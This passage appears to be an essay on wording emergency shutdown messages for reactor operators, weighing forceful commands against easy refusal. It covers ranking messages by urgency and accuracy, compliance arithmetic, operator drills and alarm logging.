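> A needless stop spoils the batch, but running without coolant could rupture the vessel.
>
> You may stop the reactor without asking anyone. If gauge F2 shows normal flow, keep it running and call the shift supervisor.

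The last sentence, which is an addition, states what would justify refusing, so that refusal depends on a reading rather than the operator's confidence. It is also untested, and it is safe only if gauge F2 doesn't share a fault with the other sensors.

The message has 77 words and takes about 19 seconds to read at 240 words per minute. The first two lines take about five seconds. An operator with six minutes has time to read all of it, but one with ten seconds should see only the first line and "Stop reactor 2".

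### Forceful commands or easy refusal

Anything that makes this message more persuasive will also make it more persuasive when sensors A and B are wrong, or when an intruder has taken control of the system and wants to shut down the reactor.

Supporters of forceful commands can point out that hesitation can also hurt people. In an emergency that lasts seconds, an operator rarely has better evidence than the system, and a list of reasons to doubt the message may only waste time. A needless stop also usually does much less harm than an explosion. By this argument, designers should accept some overcompliance in exchange for prompt action, as aviation authorities do with TCAS. A short, plain command backed by a clear rule would be enough. It needn't be harsh, since "You have no other choice" was the least successful of Milgram's prods in Burger's replication.

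The argument for giving reasons and making refusal easy is that operators are there to catch mistakes. If a plant wanted every shutdown message obeyed, it could connect the system directly to the shutdown controls, since a person who always obeys adds little except delay. Operators are useful because they might notice that another sensor gives a different reading, or that the message arrived during maintenance. They can catch such problems only if the message contains something to check and refusing doesn't take unusual courage.

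The risk of misuse strengthens this argument, because an intruder can copy the style of a genuine emergency command, and staff trained to obey that style will obey the copy. Faking a reading on an independent gauge is harder. The danger of obeying also depends on the action commanded. Obeying an unnecessary "Stop reactor 2" usually costs money, although stopping a power station can also endanger people. Obeying "Switch off overheating protection" could kill people, and a forceful tone should make an operator more suspicious of that command.

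A reasonable compromise is to rank messages by urgency and accuracy, and to use forceful wording only for those that are both urgent and nearly always right.

| Time to act | Nearly always right | Often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Short command, with a practised response | Don't rely on the operator. Improve the sensor or add automatic protection |
| Minutes | Command, followed by the reason and evidence | Condition and evidence, without a command |
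| No deadline | Recommendation with its consequences | Routine list |

This might help because people tend to respond to alarms about as often as they believe the alarms are right, a finding described by Bach et al. (2018). For example, they respond to about 90% of alarms that they think are 90% reliable. Suppose a system sends 100 urgent messages, 95 of them right, and 900 routine ones, 90 of them right. Overall, 18.5% of the messages are right, so if they all look alike, operators who respond this way follow 18.5% of each kind. If urgent messages look different, operators follow 95% of those and 10% of the routine ones.

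| | All messages alike | Urgent messages distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Right urgent messages followed, of 95 | 18 | 90 |
| Right routine messages followed, of 90 | 17 | 9 |
| Wrong messages followed, of 815 | 151 | 86 |

Operators follow five times as many of the correct urgent messages and fewer wrong ones, but they miss more of the real faults among the routine messages. The calculation assumes that operators can't tell correct messages from wrong ones within each group, so better evidence in the messages could improve both columns.

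The compromise depends on knowing how accurate each kind of message is, which is difficult for rare emergencies. Even if the first 30 shutdown messages are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 correct messages in a row. Engineers would have to rely partly on simulations, or start a new kind of message in a lower rank and promote it as evidence accumulates.

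A system that ranks the urgency of its own messages could also give them all the top rank, whether through a fault or because someone instructed it to, so separate software with fixed rules should assign the rank. That doesn't protect against someone who controls both systems, so messages asking for dangerous or irreversible actions should need confirmation from an independent source, even when they are marked urgent.

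### Drills and feedback

Pilots can respond to TCAS within seconds because they have practised. Dunn and Sands include training operators to respond among the few steps that provide most of the benefit of alarm management.

If a plant has one real shutdown message every two years, a monthly drill gives its operators 24 rehearsals for each real message. If the message is right in all 24, they practise only obeying. The Boeing pilots at Überlingen had trained on TCAS, but never with a controller who contradicted it. A better programme might make six of the 24 messages wrong for reasons the operators can detect, such as a failed sensor or a forged request. It should also include a few drills in which a supervisor and the system disagree. Too many wrong messages would teach operators to distrust a system that is usually right, so instructors should say how often real messages are wrong. No experiment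 described so far establishes the best mixture.

Drills like these should be run in a simulator. The dummy commands that Anthropic showed its testers were harmless whether people approved or refused them, but an operator who mistakes a real shutdown message for a drill could let a reactor overheat.

Drills can also show whether operators are losing the ability to tell right messages from wrong ones, provided managers record compliance with each kind separately.

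After a real message, operators should find out whether it was right. Once a reactor has been shut down, nobody can observe whether it would have overheated, so somebody has to test the sensors, inspect the pump and report back, even when the operator obeyed and nothing went wrong. Otherwise, operators learn mainly from the messages they refuse, and they may never discover that some of their shutdowns were needless.

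The NRC recommends keeping a log of alarms for analysing events. The same log could record what the operator did, how long it took and what the inspection found. After enough messages, it would provide the "9 times in 10" figure that the shutdown message needs and show whether operators refuse incorrect messages more often than correct ones.
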